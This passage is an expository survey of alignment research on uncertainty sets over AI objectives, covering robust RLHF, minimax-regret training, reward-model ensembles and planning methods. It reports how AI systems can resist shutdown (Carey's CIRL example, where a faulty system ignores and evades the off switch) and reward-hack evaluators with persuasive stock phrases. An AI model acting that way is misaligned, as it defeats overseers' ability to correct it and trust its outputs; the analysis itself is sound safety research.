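where π(y) is the probability that the reference model gives response *y*. No term in the sum can exceed 1, so Δ(y) can be at most β × ln(1/π(y)). With β = 1, the reward model may overrate a response that the reference model gives half the time by up to 0.69, and a one-in-a-thousand response by up to 6.9. This shape is sensible, because people usually compare responses drawn from the reference model, and the reward model has seen few of the rare ones.

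So ordinary RLHF with this penalty implicitly has an uncertainty set. Like an info-gap analyst's sets, it surrounds one estimate, and it grows with β. A developer who tunes β for good test results sets its size without evidence about how wrong the reward model is. The set also excludes errors that overrate the reference model's responses on average. If most of those responses are flattering and the annotators overrated flattery, the reward model's true error may be outside the set.

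Ichihara and colleagues found that their robust method outperformed many existing ones in a variety of settings, but a simple adjustment for response length did as well or better. The results therefore don't show that the worst-case guarantee caused the improvement.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, put the ball around the preference data instead. They choose the model with the smallest value of

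the maximum, over all distributions P within a distance ε of the data, of the expected loss under P.

Each member of this set is a population with somewhat different preferences, and the guarantee limits the training loss for all populations within ε. The squared error in the model's parameters provably shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where *n* is the number of data points. Earlier analyses of similar methods had shown only 1/√n, so four times as much data now cuts the bound to a quarter instead of a half. The proof assumes, among other things, that rewards are linear and that the data cover the relevant responses. The method did better than earlier robust and ordinary methods in three sets of tests, including some on mixtures of preferences that were not in the training data.

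The choice of distance determines which populations the set can include. With the KL or chi-squared distance, the populations can only reweight preferences that occur in the data, so a group that nobody surveyed has no weight in any of them, however large ε is. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability moves between preferences and how far it moves, so the set can include populations with preferences that don't occur in the data.

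### Sets of training environments

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a simulated mouse that gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to run to that corner and keep doing so after the cheese is moved. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

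The uncertainty set here contains mazes, and there is only one objective, which is to reach the cheese. Standard training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is in the corner in all but 1% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may leave the mouse with the goal of reaching the corner.

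Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that looks for mazes where the mouse's regret, its shortfall from the best possible result, is largest. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle get the best possible result in every maze, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. If training brings the maximum regret down to 0.02, the mouse's regret is at most 0.02 in any maze in the set, and therefore in any mix of them.

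Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of mazes that separate the two goals between 0.001% and 10%. With standard training, agents learned the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, every regret-based method taught agents the right goal at 1%. The best method did this in all three worlds at every share tested, but it calculated the highest possible score in each maze exactly, which is rarely possible outside such small problems.

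With a more realistic estimate of regret, the same method did worse than standard training in a world with keys and chests. All the methods also failed when the revealing mazes were too rare for the adversary to find. Letting the adversary edit other mazes into revealing ones solved this, even when there were no revealing mazes at the start.

The developer chooses the set by writing the program that generates the mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes, although they expect a real reward function to be wrong there. Their method therefore addresses systems that learn the wrong goal from a good objective, so the developer still needs a good objective.

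*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) presents an economic model in which a designer does not know the AI's goal. The designer decides which patient attributes to reveal to an AI that may want to help or to harm. Revealing more information raises the best-case payoff but lowers the worst-case one, so the designer does best by revealing attributes that identify small groups with a high need for treatment.

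### When no response suits every candidate

A cautious developer might allow a response only if it is good under every remaining candidate objective. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows that this rule can leave no response to choose. The paper studies systems that draw several responses from a fixed model and select one, where each response is either good or bad and the true reward function belongs to a known class.

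In their example, every prompt has the same two possible responses, standard and alternative. Each candidate reward function has one exceptional prompt. On all other prompts, the standard response is good and the alternative may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt, the roles are reversed. The system isn't told which prompt is exceptional.

For a new prompt, only the standard response is acceptable under some of the remaining candidates, and only the alternative is acceptable under others. No response is acceptable under all of them, so the pessimistic rule rejects both. Minimax regret can't decide between the two responses either, because each has a maximum regret of 1. Yet a system that always gives the standard response is wrong on at most one prompt. If that prompt is common, it will probably appear in the training data, and the system can learn the exception there.

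Hanneke and colleagues therefore use a tournament. The system learns to tell which of two responses is good when exactly one of them is. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of responses and returns the response with the most wins. Suppose *B* of the responses are bad, and the system is correct whenever it compares a good response with a bad one. Each good response then wins at least *B* times. A bad response can beat only other bad ones, so it wins at most *B* − 1 times, and the response with the most wins is good.

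The number of responses needed depends on how often the fixed model produces a good one. If at least 20% of its responses are good, 24 responses are enough for a 99% chance that at least one is good. Whether the system can learn the comparisons depends on the class of reward functions. Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension of a class as the largest number of response pairs for which, whichever response in each pair is labeled good and the other bad, some reward function in the class matches all the labels. They prove that learning is possible if and only if this dimension is finite. In the example it is 1.

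The theory assumes a class of candidate rewards, and the proof requires that class to contain the true reward. The guarantee is also weaker than a worst-case one, because it limits how often the system responds badly to prompts like those in training but doesn't protect against each remaining candidate on each prompt. That is reasonable if a bad response is merely annoying. If the exceptional prompt is a question about a drug dose, a low average error rate isn't enough, and the system would do better to ask someone.

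## When the intended objective is outside the set

A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them, and to stop when they tell it to. Researchers have studied this in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a system tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and others proved that, under certain conditions, such a system will let a person switch it off. The proof assumes that the system's beliefs about the reward are correct, which they can't be if the intended objective isn't among those the system considers possible.

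### A shutdown command treated as evidence

Such a system treats a shutdown command as evidence about the person's reward. A sensible person gives the command when continuing would do harm, so the command lowers the system's estimate of the value of continuing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this can fail.

In one of Carey's examples, the system can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error, in which case the system treats the risky action as worth 2 + 52θ.

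| | Safe action | Risky action, true worth | Risky action, according to the faulty system |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

A sound system follows the person's advice because the advice reveals θ. A faulty system also has two candidate objectives, one for each value of θ, but the risky action is better under both, so no advice can change its choice. It would also choose the risky action under the worst-case rule or minimax regret.

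In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1. The person loses 50 in those cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, because the person gets 2 whenever θ is 0, and 1 when θ is 1 and the system is sound. The expected value is therefore at most −1.05, so the person would do better not to use the system.

Now suppose the person can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the system has started the risky action but before that action does any damage. Under the faulty system's two candidate objectives, carrying on is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than shutting down, so the system treats the order as a mistake and ignores it.

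Engineers could instead hard-code the shutdown so that the command overrides the system's own choice. The person can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. This policy yields 1 with a sound system and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty system can find a way to avoid being shut down, it will do so, and the result is again a loss of 50.

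Carey tries two ways of removing the motive to avoid the switch. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even a sound system shut down, so nobody benefits. The second gives the system, on shutdown, the reward it would have received by carrying on from that point. This works if the detour slightly lowers the system's reward, but fails if the detour slightly raises it.

The size of the loss depends on invented numbers. With the same 10% chance of a sign error, the person would break even if the harm were 29 instead of 50. So the example proves that such a failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a later post on the same subject, also points out that every method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly. But an off switch is meant for times when something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest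 of the system being right. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

The original proof assumes a single round, a rational person and free feedback. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* reports that minor changes to these assumptions can produce systems that resist correction, even without a programming error. The post adds that behaviour close to the ideal may still protect against the most catastrophic outcomes.

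Testing the system first may not reveal that its model is missing a distinction. One proposal is for the system to obey for a trial period, check how well its model predicts the person's orders, and keep obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey imagines a system whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The system predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and then takes the bad action every time.

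Even if the set includes the intended objective, the system may not identify it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a system with two candidate goals can remain uncertain which is the true one after watching a person act. Suppose that only one action serves the true goal, while that action and another serve a rival goal equally well. If the system starts at even odds and sees the person take the action that serves both goals, its belief in the true goal rises only to two thirds.

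### Attributes that no candidate mentions

The faulty system had the right factors with the wrong sign. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how much harm can follow when a factor is missing altogether, in a model where a person values several attributes of the world but gives the system an objective that covers only some of them. The paper calls this objective a proxy.

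Their example is a content recommendation service. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The table shows how the system changes from an invented starting point.

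| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 each | 6 each | 4 | 16 |
| Spare attention used up | 3.7 each | 6 each | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Balanced | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises total utility. Past the balanced point, the system can raise the proxy further only by taking attention away from diversity and well-being, which lowers total utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually drops below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

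The damage here is limited because the omitted attributes stop at zero. The theorem covers cases where they can fall further. It says that optimising the proxy fully will push utility down to any level *u*, however low, if these conditions hold:

- The attributes compete for limited resources, and utility increases with every attribute.
- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
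- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, where "low enough" depends on *u*.

The compactness condition is also necessary for the result to hold for every proxy. Diminishing returns typically satisfy it. The condition holds if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each attribute always uses at least some minimum of resources per unit, and the utility from spending a further unit of resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as that attribute grows.

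In an invented case that meets the conditions, the proxy contains *x* and omits *y*, resources require x + y ≤ 10, and utility is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y). With 5 of each, utility is about −0.06. A system that maximises *x* drives *y* to its floor. Utility then ends at about −1 if the floor is 0, about −32 if it is −5, and about −1,024 if it is −10. The loss is finite for any particular floor, so "without limit" means that no single bound holds for all possible floors.

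Adding candidates offers no protection if they all omit *y*. If each candidate increases continuously with every included attribute, so does the lowest score over a finite number of them. That lowest score therefore counts as a proxy, and the theorem applies to the worst-case rule. The theorem also applies to minimax regret if each candidate has a finite best score.

How far the theorem applies to real systems depends mainly on whether the omitted attribute competes with the included ones. Omitting air quality from an email assistant's objective does little harm, because writing clearer emails doesn't worsen air quality. A recommender system that competes for people's time in the evening, however, may considerably reduce their sleep. The amount of optimisation also matters, since a system that stopped at the balanced stage in the table would have benefited its users.

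Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies and a combination of them. The first is to make the system keep every attribute the proxy omits at its current value. If the proxy is the person's own utility with those values fixed, then every gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

With the second remedy, the person replaces the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the system might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first update. In that worst case, the person's best option is to switch the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the included ones. At each update, the person includes the attributes that currently yield the most utility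 per unit of resources. Utility then rises until the most valuable attributes all yield the same amount per unit, provided the system changes the world only a little between updates.

With the remedies combined, the system trades only between the most and least valuable attributes at each step and holds the rest fixed, which leads to the best feasible state.

Regular updates require the person to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those left out of the proxy. They help with attributes that are hard to specify or measure, but not with attributes nobody has thought of. They also work only if the system lets people change its objective, which the faulty system in Carey's example would have an incentive to prevent.

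### Reward models that make the same mistake

A developer can also build a set of candidate objectives by training several reward models and scoring each response with all of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. They labelled the data with a larger reward model instead of people, and in some tests they mislabelled 25% of the examples to imitate human disagreement.

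They wanted to prevent overoptimisation, in which a response's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. When a system picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved quality by up to about 30% over the average single model, or 75% with mislabelled data. Neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation in these tests. In reinforcement learning, the rules prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

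Coste and colleagues say the lowest-score rule prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. This is a weaker requirement than having the intended objective in the set, because a different member can supply the low score for each bad response. But the rule doesn't protect against a response that all five members overrate.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such responses using preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. For the task of summarising Reddit posts, they used a larger reward model to judge whether the summaries each method chose were better than the original system's.

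| Reward used to choose summaries | Share judged better than the original system's |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The more varied ensemble did best, but it did not stop the system from exploiting errors the members shared. In tests of a helpful assistant, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data, but about half of the system's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers.

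Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles represent uncertainty well for responses near the models' decision boundaries, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data. Optimisation moves responses into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Part of the similarity comes from the language model underlying each reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference remained when Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference data. Five reward models built on Gemma are therefore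 likely to share its leaning, even if they are trained with different seeds.

Using evaluators from different model families should help, but it has not been enough on its own. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school mathematics by asking four evaluators from different families whether its answers were correct. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and most of the evaluators accepted them. Showing a single evaluator the true answer to 1% of the training questions largely prevented the collapse.

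Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why a few true answers can do what extra evaluators cannot. Suppose judge *j*'s error on a response is c + uⱼ, where *c* is an error that all the judges share and uⱼ is the judge's own, independent of the others. With *J* judges,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,
expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

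If both variances are 1, going from one judge to four reduces the variance of the average error from 2 to 1.25, but a hundred judges only reduce it to 1.01. Disagreement between judges doesn't depend on *c*, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong. *c* also can't be inferred from the scores alone. If every judge gives a flattering answer 2 points too many, the scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better, and only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases.

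If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, then *J* judges are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four of their real judges were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two. Combining five judges still helped a little. It raised the share of selected answers that were correct by about 3 percentage points over single judges, and no elaborate way of weighting the judges clearly beat the plain average.

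Larger panels show the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

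*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The right answer was therefore nearly always in the set, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Under the lowest-score rule, one member's low score is enough to reject a bad response, but one mistaken member can also block a good one.

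### Feedback read with the wrong model of choice

Members of a set may also share an error because the developer misinterprets the feedback. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If an assistant wrongly assumes that she enjoys them more, it will serve her more vegetables when she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

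They analyse this mistake in a model with three situations. The ordinary situation has a reward of 0, a preparatory step towards a goal has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a large reward, here 20. The system then returns to the ordinary situation, where each attempt to start again has a 1 in 15 chance of success. The system can also stay at the preparatory step indefinitely.

Suppose people judge a move by the rewards they expect later as well as by its immediate reward, and so approve of the preparatory step. The usual learning method assumes that their choices reflect only the immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves, the method then learns the long-run value of each situation instead of its reward. With these numbers, and the ordinary situation set to 0, the result is:

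| Situation | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Preparatory step | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

Repeatedly going for the goal earns a true average of 1.1 per move. Under the learned reward, it appears to earn 2.1, while staying at the preparatory step appears to earn 16.8. The system therefore stays at that step forever and earns a true average of −1, the worst possible result.

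More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited number of comparisons. The feedback narrows the feasible set to one reward function, up to a constant, and that function is wrong. By Lazzati and Metelli's measure of uninformativeness, the developer would have nothing left to learn. Allowing for both accounts of how people choose would be safer, because it makes the set larger but keeps the true reward in it.

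A much smaller error can cause the failure. If the learned reward is right about the other two situations, the system stays at the preparatory step whenever the learned reward there is above 1.25. Small errors matter because the system can reach the goal only rarely but can repeat the preparatory step freely. Marklund and colleagues prove this result only for their three situations, but they expect similar trouble in other environments with those features. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a system had to climb a ladder to get a key. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely because its learned reward gave credit for getting close.

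They also describe a hypothetical case in which people want a system to shut down. If the system learns to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake, it may stay on to keep taking them.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Learning theorists use the term "realisability" for the assumption that the set contains the truth. This assumption is hard to satisfy when the world contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside the class. If Bob's strategy is outside it, Alice's assumption is false.

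*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), part of a research programme known as infra-Bayesianism, weakens the assumption. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over the outcomes of each action. In this paper, a hypothesis gives a set of distributions, and the outcome may follow any distribution in the set, with a different one applying each time. For example, a household robot could have precise probabilities for how objects move but only a loose range for what people will do. Such a hypothesis is true if the world stays within its limits, so several can be true at once.

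The value of a hypothesis *h* is the best guarantee it supports:

V(h) = the maximum over actions a of the minimum, over all distributions P in h(a), of the expected reward.

The learner doesn't know which hypotheses are true. Its regret after *T* rounds is

T × V(h) − its expected total reward,

where *h* is a true hypothesis and the world behaves as badly as *h* allows. Suppose a true hypothesis is that a delivery robot succeeds 60% to 90% of the time if it uses the corridor, depending on the people there, and 50% of the time if it uses the lift. The value is 60%. A learner with low regret will eventually succeed at least about 60% of the time, even though nobody has a model of the people. It might have managed 90%, but the guarantee doesn't cover that. Appel and Kosoy chose this modest standard partly because matching the best action in hindsight can take impossibly long in such settings.

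For repeated tasks with a finite number of situations, a 2025 proof showed that total regret over T tasks can be limited to growing about as fast as √T. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3). Halving the average regret per task now takes about four times as many tasks instead of eight, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for the special case where the reward is linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking actions to average outcomes. Its regret again grows roughly as √T, and no learner can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. They also proved that several small extensions of this case are NP-hard, so these almost certainly have no fast exact method.

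A simpler learner in the same paper, with regret of about T^(2/3), starts with a small set of expected outcomes. It chooses the action whose worst case in that set is best and repeats it many times. If the average outcome falls outside the set, the learner enlarges the set. The guarantee still requires at least one hypothesis in the original class to be true, but that hypothesis can leave much unspecified.

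Both papers assume that the learner knows the reward function, so their guarantees cover ignorance about the world, such as how people will behave in a corridor, but not about what those people want.

A developer could also try writing partial hypotheses about objectives, for example that a user values accuracy at least as much as brevity, and leave everything else open. But then the worst-case rule can't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones, which is the same problem as with a set that excludes nothing. To avoid this, the developer would still have to rule out some objectives, and could again rule out the intended one.

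## Which features of planning carry over to AI objectives

A developer who writes down candidate objectives has to leave some out, and may leave out the intended one. Planners face the same choice with futures and have worked for decades on ways to expose it to criticism. The argument for borrowing their methods goes roughly like this:

1. Planners and AI developers both make conditional guarantees, which hold only if the truth is in a set.
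2. In both fields, people choose the set.
3. Planners have tested ways to expose that choice to criticism.
4. AI developers should therefore adopt those ways.

The first premise is true of methods that work with an explicit set. Lazzati and Metelli, as planners often do, consider the worst case because they have no probability distribution over the set's members. But most developers train on a single reward model and promise nothing about a set, so they would first have to specify one.

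The second premise is also true, but an AI developer can sometimes check the makeup of an uncertainty set against evidence. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a small ensemble of reward functions that reproduces the spread of people's judgements. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward functions with about 70% of the weight should score it higher. A planner can't check a set of possible river flows this way, because only one future will happen. The developer still chooses the annotators and what to ask them.

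The third premise is the weakest. Experiments have shown that changing an uncertainty set can reveal fragile scores and rankings, but they haven't shown that planners who check for this fragility end up with better reservoirs.

### The debate over importing these methods

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In 2020 a post on its main forum, *How to think about an uncertain future*, urged members who worry about the far future to learn from military planners and risk managers. It argued that when uncertainty is high, these groups rely less on multiplying probabilities by values and instead look for a plan's vulnerabilities.

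Some readers thought the post attacked a straw man, because major funders already treat such calculations as one input among several. Another asked for evidence that the borrowed tools work. The post's author had no historical evidence, pointed to theoretical arguments and personal impressions, and called them "pretty weak evidence" overall. One reader suspected that people give up forecasting because it is hard and exposes them to criticism, but later came to view the post more favorably.

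The most promising defence came from a commenter who compared a planner's simple model with the one the planner would build given unlimited time. A plan that is optimal in the simple model may score highly because of that model's errors. A rule that accepts a robust plan instead of the optimal one may depend less on those errors, and so do better when judged by the ideal model. That seems plausible, but someone would have to test it on cases where the better model is available.

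Proposals for AI policy followed. *Rebooting AI governance*, a 2023 post by Max Reddel, suggests simulating governments, companies and users, then searching for policies that hold up in tens of thousands of scenarios. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* (2026) reports no known use of such simulations in AI governance so far, and warns that if many think tanks adapt the same model, they may all fail together. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry where AI companies and agencies would file their planned responses to specified crises.

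The closest thing to a trial is a pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They chose four kinds of crisis, such as loss of control over an AI system, and described each by three yes-or-no features, giving eight combinations per kind. They wanted to avoid a lopsided set like an earlier American one, in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism. They then rated how useful various government capabilities would be in each scenario.

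Most of the decision rules Mengesha and colleagues tried ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries near the top. One rule differed: it counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, and it favoured containing deployed systems. Mengesha and colleagues treat the ranking as tentative because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They also concede that, without explicit weights, the library's composition acts as a weighting.

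These projects vary the ways an AI crisis might unfold, which planners would call futures. They therefore provide little evidence about candidate objectives, which differ from futures in at least five ways.

### Bounds and dimensions

River flow has physical limits and a historical record. Planners dispute the bounds, but they agree on measuring flow as a volume of water over time. Candidate AI objectives have no agreed dimensions, let alone ranges, because a developer can always think of something else that somebody might care about.

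Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use a single objective function when the objectives can't be reduced to one another. One alternative is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Designers then don't have to invent a rate for trading liberty against safety, for example, but someone still has to specify both as objectives.

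Forum critics have called any restriction of the uncertainty set arbitrary. Minimax regret gives extreme cases a lot of influence, so its users will want to remove the implausible ones, but they have no principled way to decide where to stop. One supporter replied that analysts have methods for selecting scenarios and can involve the people affected. Another critic thought that getting anything done requires restricting values somewhat, so some values will have to lose out.

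The complaint also applies to floods and droughts, but river gauge readings can show that a planner was wrong. A developer who excludes an objective may be making a moral judgement that no measurement could correct, such as refusing to count a wish to see other people suffer. Readers need to know whether the developer left an objective out because nobody seems to hold it or because the developer thinks it shouldn't count.

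### Searching for gaps

Unlike a drought, which occurs regardless of a reservoir plan's weak points, an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, including any response that all the candidate objectives overrate.

Suppose they all badly overrate one in every thousand responses a model might write. A response picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of these. If the system writes *n* independent responses and returns the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one bad response is available to it is

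1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If one response in 1,000 is overrated, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. For a sample of 12,500, the size used in Coste and colleagues' largest tests, the chance is almost 100%. If the overrated responses also get the highest scores, the system will return one whenever the sample contains one. A developer who plans to optimise hard therefore can't accept a gap this rare, though a planner reasonably might.

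Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, collected more than 110 strategies shared by several fields. Gutfraind puts those for adaptive adversaries in a separate category and recommends considering them when a project faces threats such as business competitors or "out-of-control reasoning systems". Planning and AI objectives differ here partly in degree, since water users may also look for loopholes in a release rule. But because of this difference, a developer should test a set of objectives with a search at least as strong as the optimisation the system will later apply.

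### Disputed outcomes and late corrections

A simulator can show without dispute that Lake Powell fell below 3,500 feet, but people may disagree about whether a given response failed the objective "respect the user's privacy". The pilot on AI crises had a similar problem because the researchers had to fill in its table by judgement. They used coarse scales and wrote down their reasons before their scores.

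When failures are rare, evaluators' mistakes can produce more false failures than real ones. Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 test cases, and evaluators get 10% of all cases wrong. They will correctly label 45 failures but also label 95 successes as failures, so about two thirds of the reported failures are false. Scenario discovery may still find the real cluster of failures if the mistakes are scattered, but if the evaluators share a bias, for example against blunt answers, it will pick out the cases that trigger the bias instead.

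Planners can also correct a plan as they observe the flow. Mengesha doubts that the people governing AI can learn from their mistakes this way, because the harm may be too severe and the time to respond too short. Planners rely on signposts, observable signs that a plan needs to change. If the parties keep their information secret, a signpost may trigger only when it is already time to act. An AI system's error may also stay hidden because the people checking its work can't recognise it.

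Some errors in a reward function can still be corrected. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method that revises a flawed reward function using human feedback. The method compares the behaviour that the current reward produces with that of a reference policy. Under certain assumptions, including that both policies could still be optimal given the feedback so far, total regret stays within a constant factor of the bound for an earlier method that chose the most informative comparisons. A limit on total regret is useful when each mistake is small, but it doesn't rule out a single early mistake that nobody can undo.

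### Rescaling one objective

Candidate objectives also have no common unit. In the earlier table of release rules, rule A was the minimax-regret choice when the planner considered only the first three futures. We can now divide every score in the first column by ten.

| Option | s1, divided by ten | s2 | s3 | Maximum regret before | Maximum regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 60 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
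| B | 7 | 65 | 55 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 5.5 | 50 | 45 | 35 | 15 |

Minimax regret now selects B instead of A. The worst-case rule switches from B to A because A's lowest score is now 9, while the other options' lowest scores are 7 and 5.5.

A planner who measures every future in the same unit can't do this, because a point in the wet future is worth as much as a point in the dry one. But when the columns are candidate objectives, a developer can't tell from a person's ranking of policies how to scale a reward function, because dividing the function by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. According to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), methods based on maximising reward need a convention to fix the zero, such as subtracting the average reward. Minimax regret doesn't, as the earlier example of a majority and a minority showed, but it still needs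 a convention for the size of a point.

The Bradley-Terry model seems to provide a common scale for comparing people's preferences. If a person picks the better of two responses 73% of the time, the model gives the responses scores that differ by 1. If the person picks it 88% of the time, the scores differ by 2. But if the developer uses these differences to compare people, decisive people count for more than hesitant ones, even if the hesitant ones care just as much.

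Averaging has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) derives a result that rules out the worst-case rule in its setting, and uses the average reward across user types instead. If one type's rewards are ten times larger than the others', that type will dominate the average.

### Putting objectives on a common scale

Philosophers face this problem under moral uncertainty, when a person gives some credence to several moral theories. One popular rule, maximising expected choice-worthiness, weights each theory's verdict by the credence in it and adds up the results. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies the rule to AI agents and warns that a theory gets undue weight if its values are in "micro-utils" while another's are in "utils". It also questions whether theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology, which judges acts by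 duties and rules, share a scale.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, compares ways to put different theories' values on a common scale. Each method stretches or shrinks the values each theory assigns until some statistic is the same for all the theories.

| Method | What it makes equal | Drawback |
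|---|---|---|
| Range | Best option minus worst | Gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly all options into two levels |
| Max-mean | Best option minus average | Favours theories with a few terrible options |
| Mean-min | Average option minus worst | Favours theories with a few excellent options |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | Can change if somebody lists an option twice |

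They also consider two methods based on average absolute differences, which behave much like variance.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by a principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence, and they tentatively prefer variance normalisation. To show how range normalisation fails, they imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad under the theory that forbids lying as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. It therefore implies that Sophie should not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

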